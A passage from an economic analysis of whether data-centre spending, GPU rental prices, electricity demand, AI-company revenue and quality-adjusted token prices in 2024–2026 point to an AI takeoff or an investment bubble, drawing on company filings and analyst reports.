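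Rivalry could make firms build too much even if each of them judges the technology correctly. Suppose five equal firms each build enough to serve 40% of the market. Together they would have twice the capacity that customers need, and anyone estimating productivity from their investment would infer a doubling that never occurred. If twofold overbuilding accounted for part of the observed factor of 2.7, the real factor would be about 1.35. Wachter and Wachter respond by applying their formula to each firm separately, as though it expected to be the sole survivor. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so no single company drives the result. But this does not answer the objection, because a firm that hopes to take its rivals' customers would also expand by a large multiple.

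Cheap finance is a weaker explanation. The required return, r, cancels out only if it is the same before and after the boom, and a fall in r would raise investment without any change in technology. But with the paper's values, a fall from 15% to 10% raises desired capital by only 22%, and r would have to drop to about −4% to explain the whole expansion. The effect is small because chips lose value so quickly that depreciation makes up most of their cost, and cheaper borrowing does little to reduce depreciation.

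Spending by well-informed firms is stronger evidence when the money is their own, and they are now running short of it. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) found that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. As outside funding grows, the spending increasingly reflects the beliefs of lenders and shareholders, who know less about the technology.

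Circular deals are a further reason for caution. In such a deal, a supplier invests in a customer, lends it money or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys from the supplier. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which has committed to secure up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Alphabet's $568 billion backlog of customer orders includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. The customers may well need the computing. But if one AI company earns less than it expects, the order, the investment and the guarantee can lose value together, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

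The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimated a potential exposure of just over $4 trillion for six firms, the five in the table and SpaceX. That figure adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The Bank was warning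 about how badly things could go if AI earnings disappoint, without predicting whether they will.

The size of AI investment alone is poor evidence for a takeoff, because a huge wave of investment can be a mistake. In the boom of the late 1990s, telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, and companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers went on to need. AI investment was just below that share in 2025 and is well above it in 2026.

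Wachter and Wachter prefer the comparison with American railways. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Its owners eventually abandoned 63% of the peak mileage, but only decades later, after income per person had nearly tripled. The comparison is reassuring about waste but less so about timing, because track stays usable for many years before traffic arrives and AI chips do not. If demand arrives five years late, most of today's equipment will be worth little. Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it assumes will last six years. In 2025 Amazon cut its own assumption for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing so quickly.

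### Why data centres raise GDP even when empty

GDP counts a data centre as investment when a company builds it, whether or not anyone uses it. Strong growth during a building boom is therefore no evidence that AI has made the economy more productive. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points. Without AI investment, business investment in equipment would have fallen.

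Data centre spending adds less to any one country's GDP than the headline figure, because GDP subtracts imports. If an American company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $4 billion. The other $6 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the chips, so world GDP rises by the full amount.

The boost to growth also lasts only while spending keeps rising. The five firms' increase of about $340 billion in 2026 equals 1.1% of American GDP. Its direct contribution to growth is at most that, because some of the money goes to imports and data centres abroad. If the firms spent the same amount again in 2027, the contribution would be zero, and a cut would reduce growth even if customers were using every chip. Net domestic product is a useful check because it deducts depreciation. Building a data centre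 adds to GDP that year even if it then sits idle, but the falling value of its chips lowers net domestic product in later years.

### Takeoff or bubble

Growth in the five firms' spending sped up from 51% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and probably to more than 80% in 2026. The forecasts for 2027 all imply a slowdown, to 44% on Wachter and Wachter's figures, a little over 50% on Goldman's and 60% on TrendForce's. Forecasts have been too low before, and TrendForce has already raised its 2027 forecast from 50%. But growth may pause in late 2026, judging by the companies' own figures. Subtracting the four firms' spending so far from their guidance leaves about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, roughly the same as in the third. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending while Fitzgerald's tally includes its leases.

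A takeoff driven by ever more chips would need growth in computing power to keep rising, so a slowdown in spending in 2027 would count against it unless each dollar bought much more computing than before. The slowdown would provide little evidence about a software takeoff, which could run on chips already installed.

In a bubble, debt and guarantees would grow while data centres stood idle, chip rental prices would fall faster than new chips could explain, and orders would come mainly from companies the sellers finance. In a takeoff, customers the sellers don't finance would fill new capacity as fast as it opened, and income from AI would pay for a growing share of the next round of spending. An ordinary successful industry could also show these signs, so identifying a takeoff would also require evidence that capability was improving faster than the extra compute could explain.

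The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Customers are using the capacity. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud unit grew 39.3% over the year to the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and Chittum gives growth of 48% for Microsoft's Azure and more than 100% for Google Cloud. Such growth is unlikely in a bubble in which nobody wants the product. But cash flow is not keeping up with spending on data centres, and some of the demand comes from AI companies that depend on investors.

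A later fall in spending would not be conclusive either. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI does raise productivity, but AI investment falls to about $441 billion a year after 2030, well below its 2026 level, because firms have finished expanding and only need to replace old equipment. If existing data centres stayed busy, that would distinguish this outcome from a burst bubble.

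## Reading the price of computing power and electricity

The hourly rent on a chip that is already running reflects what customers will pay for computing today and can move within weeks, whereas spending on data centres reflects what their owners hope to earn in later years.

If the rent for the same model of chip rises over time, demand for computing power is outrunning supply. Rent normally falls each year, because newer chips do the same work for less money. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which cloud companies began renting out in 2023. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, H100 rents rose from late 2025, although most of the industry had expected them to drop sharply once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became widely available. By spring 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

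### What sets the rent

A firm will pay for an hour on a chip only if it can do something worth at least that much with it, and competition between renters pushes the rent up towards that value. Leaving aside the AI company's margin and its other costs,

rent per hour ≈ output per chip-hour × price of output

The price of AI output can fall sharply while the rent on the chips that produce it rises. Suppose that better models and software let a chip produce 20 times as much AI output of a given quality as a year earlier, while the price of that output falls 16-fold, the yearly decline that Korinek and McKelvey estimate. The chip's rent then changes by a factor of 20/16, or 1.25, from $2.00 an hour to $2.50.

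Which of the two terms moves more depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Let *a* be output per chip, N the number of chips, and D the general strength of demand. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, then

rent = D × a^(1 − 1/ε) × N^(−1/ε)

More chips always lower the rent, but better software raises it if ε is above 1, because customers then buy so much more that total spending goes up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this pattern in AI and calls it a Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

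A takeoff that reached the wider economy could push rents much higher. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that once AI can broadly replace human work, buyers may compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The price might then stop falling even as output per chip kept rising. In the example above, a steady price would raise the rent from $2.00 to $40 within a year, unless new chips arrived fast enough to hold the rent down. Rents have not risen by anything close to that much.

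### Chip rents from 2024 to 2026

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 GPU fell from around $8 an hour to between $1 and $2 over 2024 and 2025, according to *Understanding Nvidia's Upcoming Price Increase for H100 GPU Rentals* (Miller, 2026). Amazon's cloud unit cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

Prices since then come from several kinds of contract. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 suppliers and renters about one-year contracts, which it considers the most sensitive sign of a shortage because both smaller firms and large buyers with overflow demand use them. Tunguz, an investor, follows the spot price, which short-term renters pay for spare capacity. Akash Network, a computing marketplace, gives median prices for on-demand rental, which requires no commitment. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares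 the prices of completed rentals with advertised prices, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) has the latest figures for the B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Date | Chip | Type of price | Dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
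| August 2026 | H100 | On-demand, median | 3.38 | Akash Network |
| October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | H100 | Advertised, median | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Spot | 2.31 | Tunguz |
| Mid-April 2026 | B200 | Spot | 4.95 | Tunguz |
| August 2026 | B200 | On-demand, median | 6.22 | Akash Network |
| November 2026 | B200 | Implied price | 9.52 | EconoTimes |

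Only rows with the same type of price are comparable. The contract price of an H100 rose 38% in five months. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment depreciates 25% a year. If the contract price had fallen at that rate, it would have been about $1.51 in March, so the actual price was more than 50% higher than depreciation alone would have made it. The spot figures imply that the price of the H200, an older chip than the B200, rose from about $2.03 to $3.15 in six weeks. By October the rise had slowed. The index of completed H100 rentals was 4.6% higher than a month before, but it fell 1.8% in the latest week.

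Advertised prices are a poor guide to the timing of a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that sellers of on-demand capacity keep their prices fixed for long periods and change them only when nearly all their chips are in use or the chips are idle too often. The share of chips in use therefore shows a change in demand sooner.

Averages across many chips can also mislead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median advertised rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because powerful new models joined the listings. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips, which lost value as chips ordinarily do, even during the shortage.

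High rents have also occurred before without a takeoff. Renting an H100 cost more at its earlier peak than in most of the 2026 figures, and the rent then collapsed as supply caught up.

### Demand shocks and supply shocks

Rents can rise because new chips are scarce or because demand surges, and both happened in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that first-quarter contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Advanced processor wafers and the fast memory that sits beside AI processors were also in short supply. Akash Network cites a TrendForce forecast that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's next-generation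 chips, compared with about $4 million for the current one.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, found other limits in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Asianet Newsable's summary, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of power equipment and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

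Quantities help to distinguish a surge in demand, which raises both rents and the amount of computing, from a supply shock, which raises rents but slows the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with no sign of a collapse in 2026. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. With an assumed elasticity of 1.5, that growth alone would have cut rents by 47%. If software efficiency also tripled, as it usually does in a year, rents would still have fallen by about 24%, so demand must have strengthened for them to rise. With an elasticity of 3, the same figures would raise rents by half with no change in D. Rents rose while supply was growing quickly, so in either case the main cause was on the demand side, though the shortages made the increase larger.

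The timing of price jumps is weaker evidence. Tunguz notes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. New models attract customers, but releases are now so frequent that almost any jump would fall near one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) looks at usage directly and finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

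The memory shortage is partly a result of AI demand, since AI servers need so much memory. Fear of a shortage can also raise the price of renting chips. SemiAnalysis describes customers who refuse to give up chips they have rented, others who sublet them, and cloud companies that buy early to avoid the next price increase. Such hoarding could reverse quickly.

Export controls reduce the supply of chips to the buyers they shut out, but can increase it elsewhere. If the United States blocks a sale to China, the chips can go to an American data centre, so chip rents should rise in China and fall slightly in America. A worldwide surge in demand would raise rents in both countries. Comparing rents for the same chip across countries can therefore distinguish export controls from a surge in demand, although Chinese firms may narrow the gap by renting chips abroad or smuggling them in. Epoch AI found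 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### Compute for research and compute for customers

Even when demand is pushing up the price of renting computing power, there are two possible reasons. Customers may want more AI because it has improved, in which case the price rises after capability does. AI companies may also want more computing power for their own research, and then the price rises before capability improves. The split of computing power between research and paying customers helps to distinguish these cases.

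A company that wants to make the most of its chips will divide them between research and paying customers so that an extra hour of computing is worth the same in either use. If it expects large gains from automated research, it will move chips from customers to research. This is most likely during a shortage, when it cannot rent more. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. From outside, the shift would look like tighter usage limits, higher prices and slower sales, so an observer who followed only revenue could mistake the start of a takeoff for a slump.

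The best figures come from Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For 2025, Epoch AI puts research compute at about $4.1 billion and customer compute at $2.7 billion, or 40% of the two combined.

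The customer share therefore seems to have fallen, and Anthropic spent more on research compute in six months than in all of the previous year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI worked out the 2025 figures from press reports of Anthropic's costs and profit margin. Spending has kept growing since, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

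Anthropic is giving up sales to do this. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* that the computing power employees use could bring in billions of dollars more in revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and notes its claim in the filing that it will lose to rivals if it fails. This suggests a motive, but it also makes the research share harder to interpret, because a company that fears falling behind would invest heavily in research even if it expected only modest gains.

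Less is known about the rest of the industry. Korinek and McKelvey call the split "largely unobserved" and assume that it is equal. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, use would grow 64-fold in six months, broadly in line with the 100-fold growth that OpenAI reported for a related measure over the same length of time. Neither figure measures how much of the company's total compute goes to research. A high research share also doesn't necessarily mean that a large new model is coming, because Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a small fraction of research compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work.

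The split can change from hour to hour. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest times. Other compute is harder to move. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a developer may have no control over chips that serve its models through a partner's cloud. A quarterly average is therefore more informative than a brief change in usage limits.

Frontier AI companies could also expand research by outbidding other users for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If their combined share rose rapidly and most of the increase went to research, that would be a stronger early sign of takeoff than high rental prices alone. The rise would be hard to measure precisely because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of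 how much computing power is used* (2026) infers most developers' chip counts from their spending and power capacity.

### Electricity

Because data centres need electricity, power data offer a way to check the building programme without relying on company accounts. They also help show whether the data centres are in use, since an idle one draws far less power than a busy one. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that consumption grew 17% that year, and faster still at data centres focused on AI, while world electricity demand grew 3%. This growth shows that companies are building new data centres and using them.

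The IEA's latest projection, *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), assumes that governments follow the policies they have already announced. Asianet Newsable reports that data centres in this scenario use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about double their present use, and that AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase. The new figure is only 6% above the 945 terawatt-hours reported in July in *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030* (James, 2026). Enlit World reported in April that the IEA put data centre use in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours. Reaching 1,000 by 2030 would take growth of nearly 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025, so the agency does not expect data centre power use to accelerate.

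The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their power use by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in chip sales. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would rise almost 100-fold in five years, and chips would have to do over 30 times as much computing per unit of electricity to stay within the IEA's projection. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply an improvement of about 55% in 2025, which would compound to only ninefold over five years. At that rate, either growth in computing will slow or data centres will need more electricity than the IEA expects.

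Companies request grid connections years before a data centre opens, which makes the requests an early sign, but they overstate what companies will build. Asianet Newsable reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that some will never go ahead.

Power use is a poor measure of AI capability because the amount of AI work done per unit of electricity changes so quickly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in the United States, the cost of power for AI only doubled between 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output rose more than twentyfold. Most of that increase came from better software, which cannot be measured from electricity use.

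## Reading revenue growth at AI companies

An AI company's revenue measures what customers pay for models it has released. It is a lagging sign of takeoff, because a company tests a new model and uses it for its own research before selling it. But the delay after release is short. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), a review of the company's stock market filing. Revenue should therefore reflect a jump in capability within a quarter or two of release, though it won't reflect one that the company keeps to itself.

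Revenue also helps pay for developing more capable models. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of training new models. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Once revenue exceeds compute spending, customers' payments can cover the cost of training the next model, and the company depends less on investors.

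### The figures for 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an amended securities filing cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who know what it has told investors, whose reports are collected in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is from Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and OpenAI's is calculated from its reported growth of 18% in the second quarter. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

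| 2026 | Anthropic | Growth on the quarter | OpenAI | Growth on the quarter | Both | Growth on the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | – | 5.7 | – | 10.4 | – |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 144% | 6.7 | 18% | 18.3 | 76% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 47% | 10.0 | 49% | 27.0 | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold over the year to the third quarter, doubling every 3.3 months on average. The doubling time was 2.3 months in the faster quarter and 5.4 months in the slower one. OpenAI's third-quarter growth implies a doubling time of just over five months. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), its revenue nearly tripled over the year, which implies a doubling time of almost eight months.

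Young companies normally grow more slowly as they get larger, but Anthropic's average pace has barely changed. Lorica gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. Growth then sped up in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that first-half revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion, so it was about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. That implies roughly $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, up about 45% on the quarter before. Revenue more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, and then growth fell back to 47%. Two quarters of faster growth at a company this size are not enough to show a takeoff in the AI sector, which requires growth that keeps speeding up.

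Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter. Anthropic's was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but it included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes and doesn't reflect how the business is doing. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but fell from 150% to 109% of revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, apparently without the adjustments.

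OpenAI therefore spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns, and investors have to supply the difference. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that the company is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and suggests that slower revenue growth may be one reason. Weak sales can slow a takeoff by reducing the money for compute, even while the technology is improving.

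### How far the growth could run

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion. It would have to double 3.9 times to reach 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion, and 7.2 times to reach 10%.

| If revenue doubles every | Time to 1% of world output | Time to 10% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 3.3 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| 5.4 months | 21 months | 39 months |

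At the past year's pace, Anthropic's sales would exceed today's world output in just under three years. The company expects its growth rate to decline, and it probably will, because most of the growth came from a rise in revenue per dollar spent on serving customers. In its accounts, that figure rose from about $1.10 to about $6.80 over the year to the first half of 2026, as revenue rose 14-fold and the cost of serving customers rose 135%. Another sixfold rise would mean charging about $40 for each dollar of cost, and competitors would undercut Anthropic long before its prices got that high.

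Customers' budgets also limit revenue. Lorica notes that Anthropic's filing values the annual output of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion, so sales of $10 trillion would equal about a quarter of it. If AI did all of that work at a tenth of the present cost, sales would be only about $4 trillion unless customers bought more work. Revenue could therefore level off well below 10% of world output even while AI transforms the economy.

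### Annualised and recognised revenue

Annualised revenue is an informal figure. A company takes its sales over a recent quarter, month or even a single day and scales them up to a year. Recognised revenue is what the company has earned over a past period under accounting rules. The two can differ widely when sales are growing, even if both are correct. If sales grow steadily by a factor G each quarter, and revenue for the quarter is R, then

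annualised revenue at the end of the quarter = 4R × ln G / (1 − 1/G)

For OpenAI's third quarter, R is $10 billion and G is 1.49, which gives about $48.5 billion. That is close to the $50 billion OpenAI reported to investors for the end of September, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean the company exaggerated. But the $50 billion is partly a forecast. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, based on recent use. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

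At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below what the company had expected. If it stays there through December, recognised revenue for the fourth quarter will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third, even though sales will not have grown during the quarter. Recognised revenue is harder to inflate than annualised revenue, but it can take months to show a turning point.

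Anthropic's sales may also have stalled. If they grew steadily at the second quarter's rate, they had reached about $70 billion annualized by the end of June. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, so on that assumption sales did not grow over the summer. Growth may instead have slowed before June, and only monthly figures could show which happened. The reported 47% growth probably overstates how fast sales were rising by the summer. Mowshowitz thinks growth is likely to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

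### Partner sales and double counting

The two companies also record sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. On some partner sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the full amount because it considers itself the seller, responsible for delivering the product, while OpenAI considers the net figure more accurate.

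This choice led to a large error in the news. In September several outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, and in October the reported figure dropped to $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI's sales, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

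If the same ratio holds for quarterly revenue, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, so Anthropic's lead is much smaller than it looks. The trend hardly changes if we apply the ratio to all three quarters, with combined growth slowing from 66% to 48% instead of from 76% to 47%. Gross revenue is better for measuring how much customers spend on AI, and net revenue is better for measuring how much a company has left to spend on compute and staff.

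Adding up revenue across the industry can overstate customer spending, because AI companies buy from one another. Suppose a software firm charges $100 for a coding tool and pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, and Anthropic pays Amazon $30 for computing. The three firms together report $190 of revenue, but the final customer has spent only $100. If more firms come between the chips and the customer, the total can grow even when customers spend no more.

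Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, rents computing to it, and sells its Claude models to business customers. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the stake was worth about $74 billion on paper. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and the largest counterparties for its revenue. Sales through Amazon and Google may still come from independent customers, so an observer would need to know who ultimately pays.

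### Rivals, price cuts and shortages

One company's revenue can rise or fall quickly as customers switch suppliers, even if overall demand for AI stays the same. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than its revenue for that quarter.

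Some customers probably moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth fell as OpenAI's rose, and The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Combining the two companies' revenue removes the effect of customers moving between them, and combined growth still fell. These moves therefore cannot fully explain the slowdown, although some customers may have gone to Google or other suppliers.

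Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown either. The company estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back raises growth only from 47% to just over 50%. Even that adjustment may be too large, because lower prices encourage customers to use more.

A shortage of computing power could also explain the slowdown. When a company has no spare chips, supply limits its revenue, so revenue is a poor measure of demand. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought compute under short-term contracts, although it cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. A company with idle chips would have had little reason to do so. But Anthropic also needs chips for research, so the purchases do not prove that it was turning customers away. Williams calls the slowdown the biggest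 open question about the company's finances.

### Why revenue could flatten as a takeoff begins

A company that expects AI to speed up its research might sell less on purpose. It could move chips to research, or keep its best model for its own staff so that rivals cannot use it or learn from it.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that moving chips from serving customers to research would be expensive. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and Kahn puts spending on compute and infrastructure for research at another $9.7 billion. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion went on compute, turning away every customer would have raised research compute by about a quarter but lost $16 billion in sales. EconoTimes' lower figure of $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure would make the increase a little over a third. A company might reduce its service during a shortage, but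 it would need to expect enormous gains from research to give up most of its business.

Withholding a model takes no extra compute, but the company risks losing customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so a company that stopped releasing them while its rivals continued could lose much of its business within months. Withholding is therefore more plausible for a company far ahead of its rivals, or for several companies that all do it at once.

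*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a leader. Its fictional company has annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars by late 2026. In early 2027 the company keeps its newest model for internal research, and it waits until July to release a cheaper version of a later one. Sales at Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the scale forecast in the scenario. That supports its forecast of demand, but it is weak evidence for the takeoff that follows, because a product could earn as much without speeding up research. Unlike the fictional company, real AI companies have close rivals, so they have more to lose by holding back a model.

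Prices are the easiest way to tell whether a company's sales are flat because it is diverting compute to research or because demand is weak. In the first case, it will raise prices or tighten usage limits and keep buying chips, while in the second it will offer discounts and try to reduce its commitments. If rivals' sales keep growing while one company's stall, that company probably has a problem with its product. The best evidence that compute is being diverted would come from inside the company, if the most capable model its staff use moved further ahead of the best one on sale while research took a growing share of compute.

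By these tests, OpenAI's flat autumn revenue looks like the result of ordinary competition. The company had already cut prices, and it released its new model, GPT-6.2, instead of holding it back. Several early testers disliked the model, though one praised its ability to operate a computer. Landymore reports that customers have not increased their spending, and Forlini reports that Google's newest model is gaining market share.

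Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter is harder to interpret, because its discounts suggest competition while its expensive compute suggests a shortage. The share of the company's research that AI did on its own rose sharply between March and August, so the slower revenue growth is not evidence that research slowed too.

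## Reading the falling price of AI output

Revenue measures how much customers spend on AI, but not how much AI they get. AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. A token from a 2026 model is worth far more than one from 2023, so a useful price series follows the cost of a fixed level of performance. Like revenue, this quality-adjusted price lags behind capability, but it should move before wages and productivity. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an early sign that AI will spread through the rest of the economy.

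### Building the index

The simplest method is to follow the list price of each model from month to month, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for software in its consumer price index. This misses most of the change, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices measured this way fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

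Korinek and McKelvey instead sort models into tiers by their scores on AI tests and record the price of the cheapest model in each tier. Their data come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, who collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. For each pair of consecutive months, the index averages the price changes across tiers with a formula that statistical agencies also use, the Fisher index:

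price change = √[(Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁)]

Here p is the price in a tier, q is the quantity bought, and 0 and 1 stand for the earlier and later month. Suppose the cheapest basic model costs $1 per million tokens and the cheapest advanced one costs $10, and customers buy 100 million basic tokens and 10 million advanced ones. A month later the prices are $0.80 and $7, and customers buy 100 million and 20 million. The first month's purchases cost $200 and would cost $150 at the second month's prices, a fall of 25%. The second month's purchases cost $220 and would have cost $300 at the first month's prices, a fall of 27%. The index combines the two into a fall of 26%.

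Multiplying the monthly changes together gives the change over a longer period. If prices fall 26% every month, tokens become 36 times cheaper within a year, close to the 35-fold annual fall that Korinek and McKelvey find in the real data. A new top tier enters the index only in its second month, so an expensive new model doesn't raise the index when it launches.

The last step corrects for newer models writing more before they reach a conclusion. The number of tokens they use on test questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year, so dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold annual fall in the price of AI output.

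### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI output has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and estimated that it falls 16-fold a year. The two estimates are closer than they look, since they are equivalent to quarterly falls of 47% and 50%.

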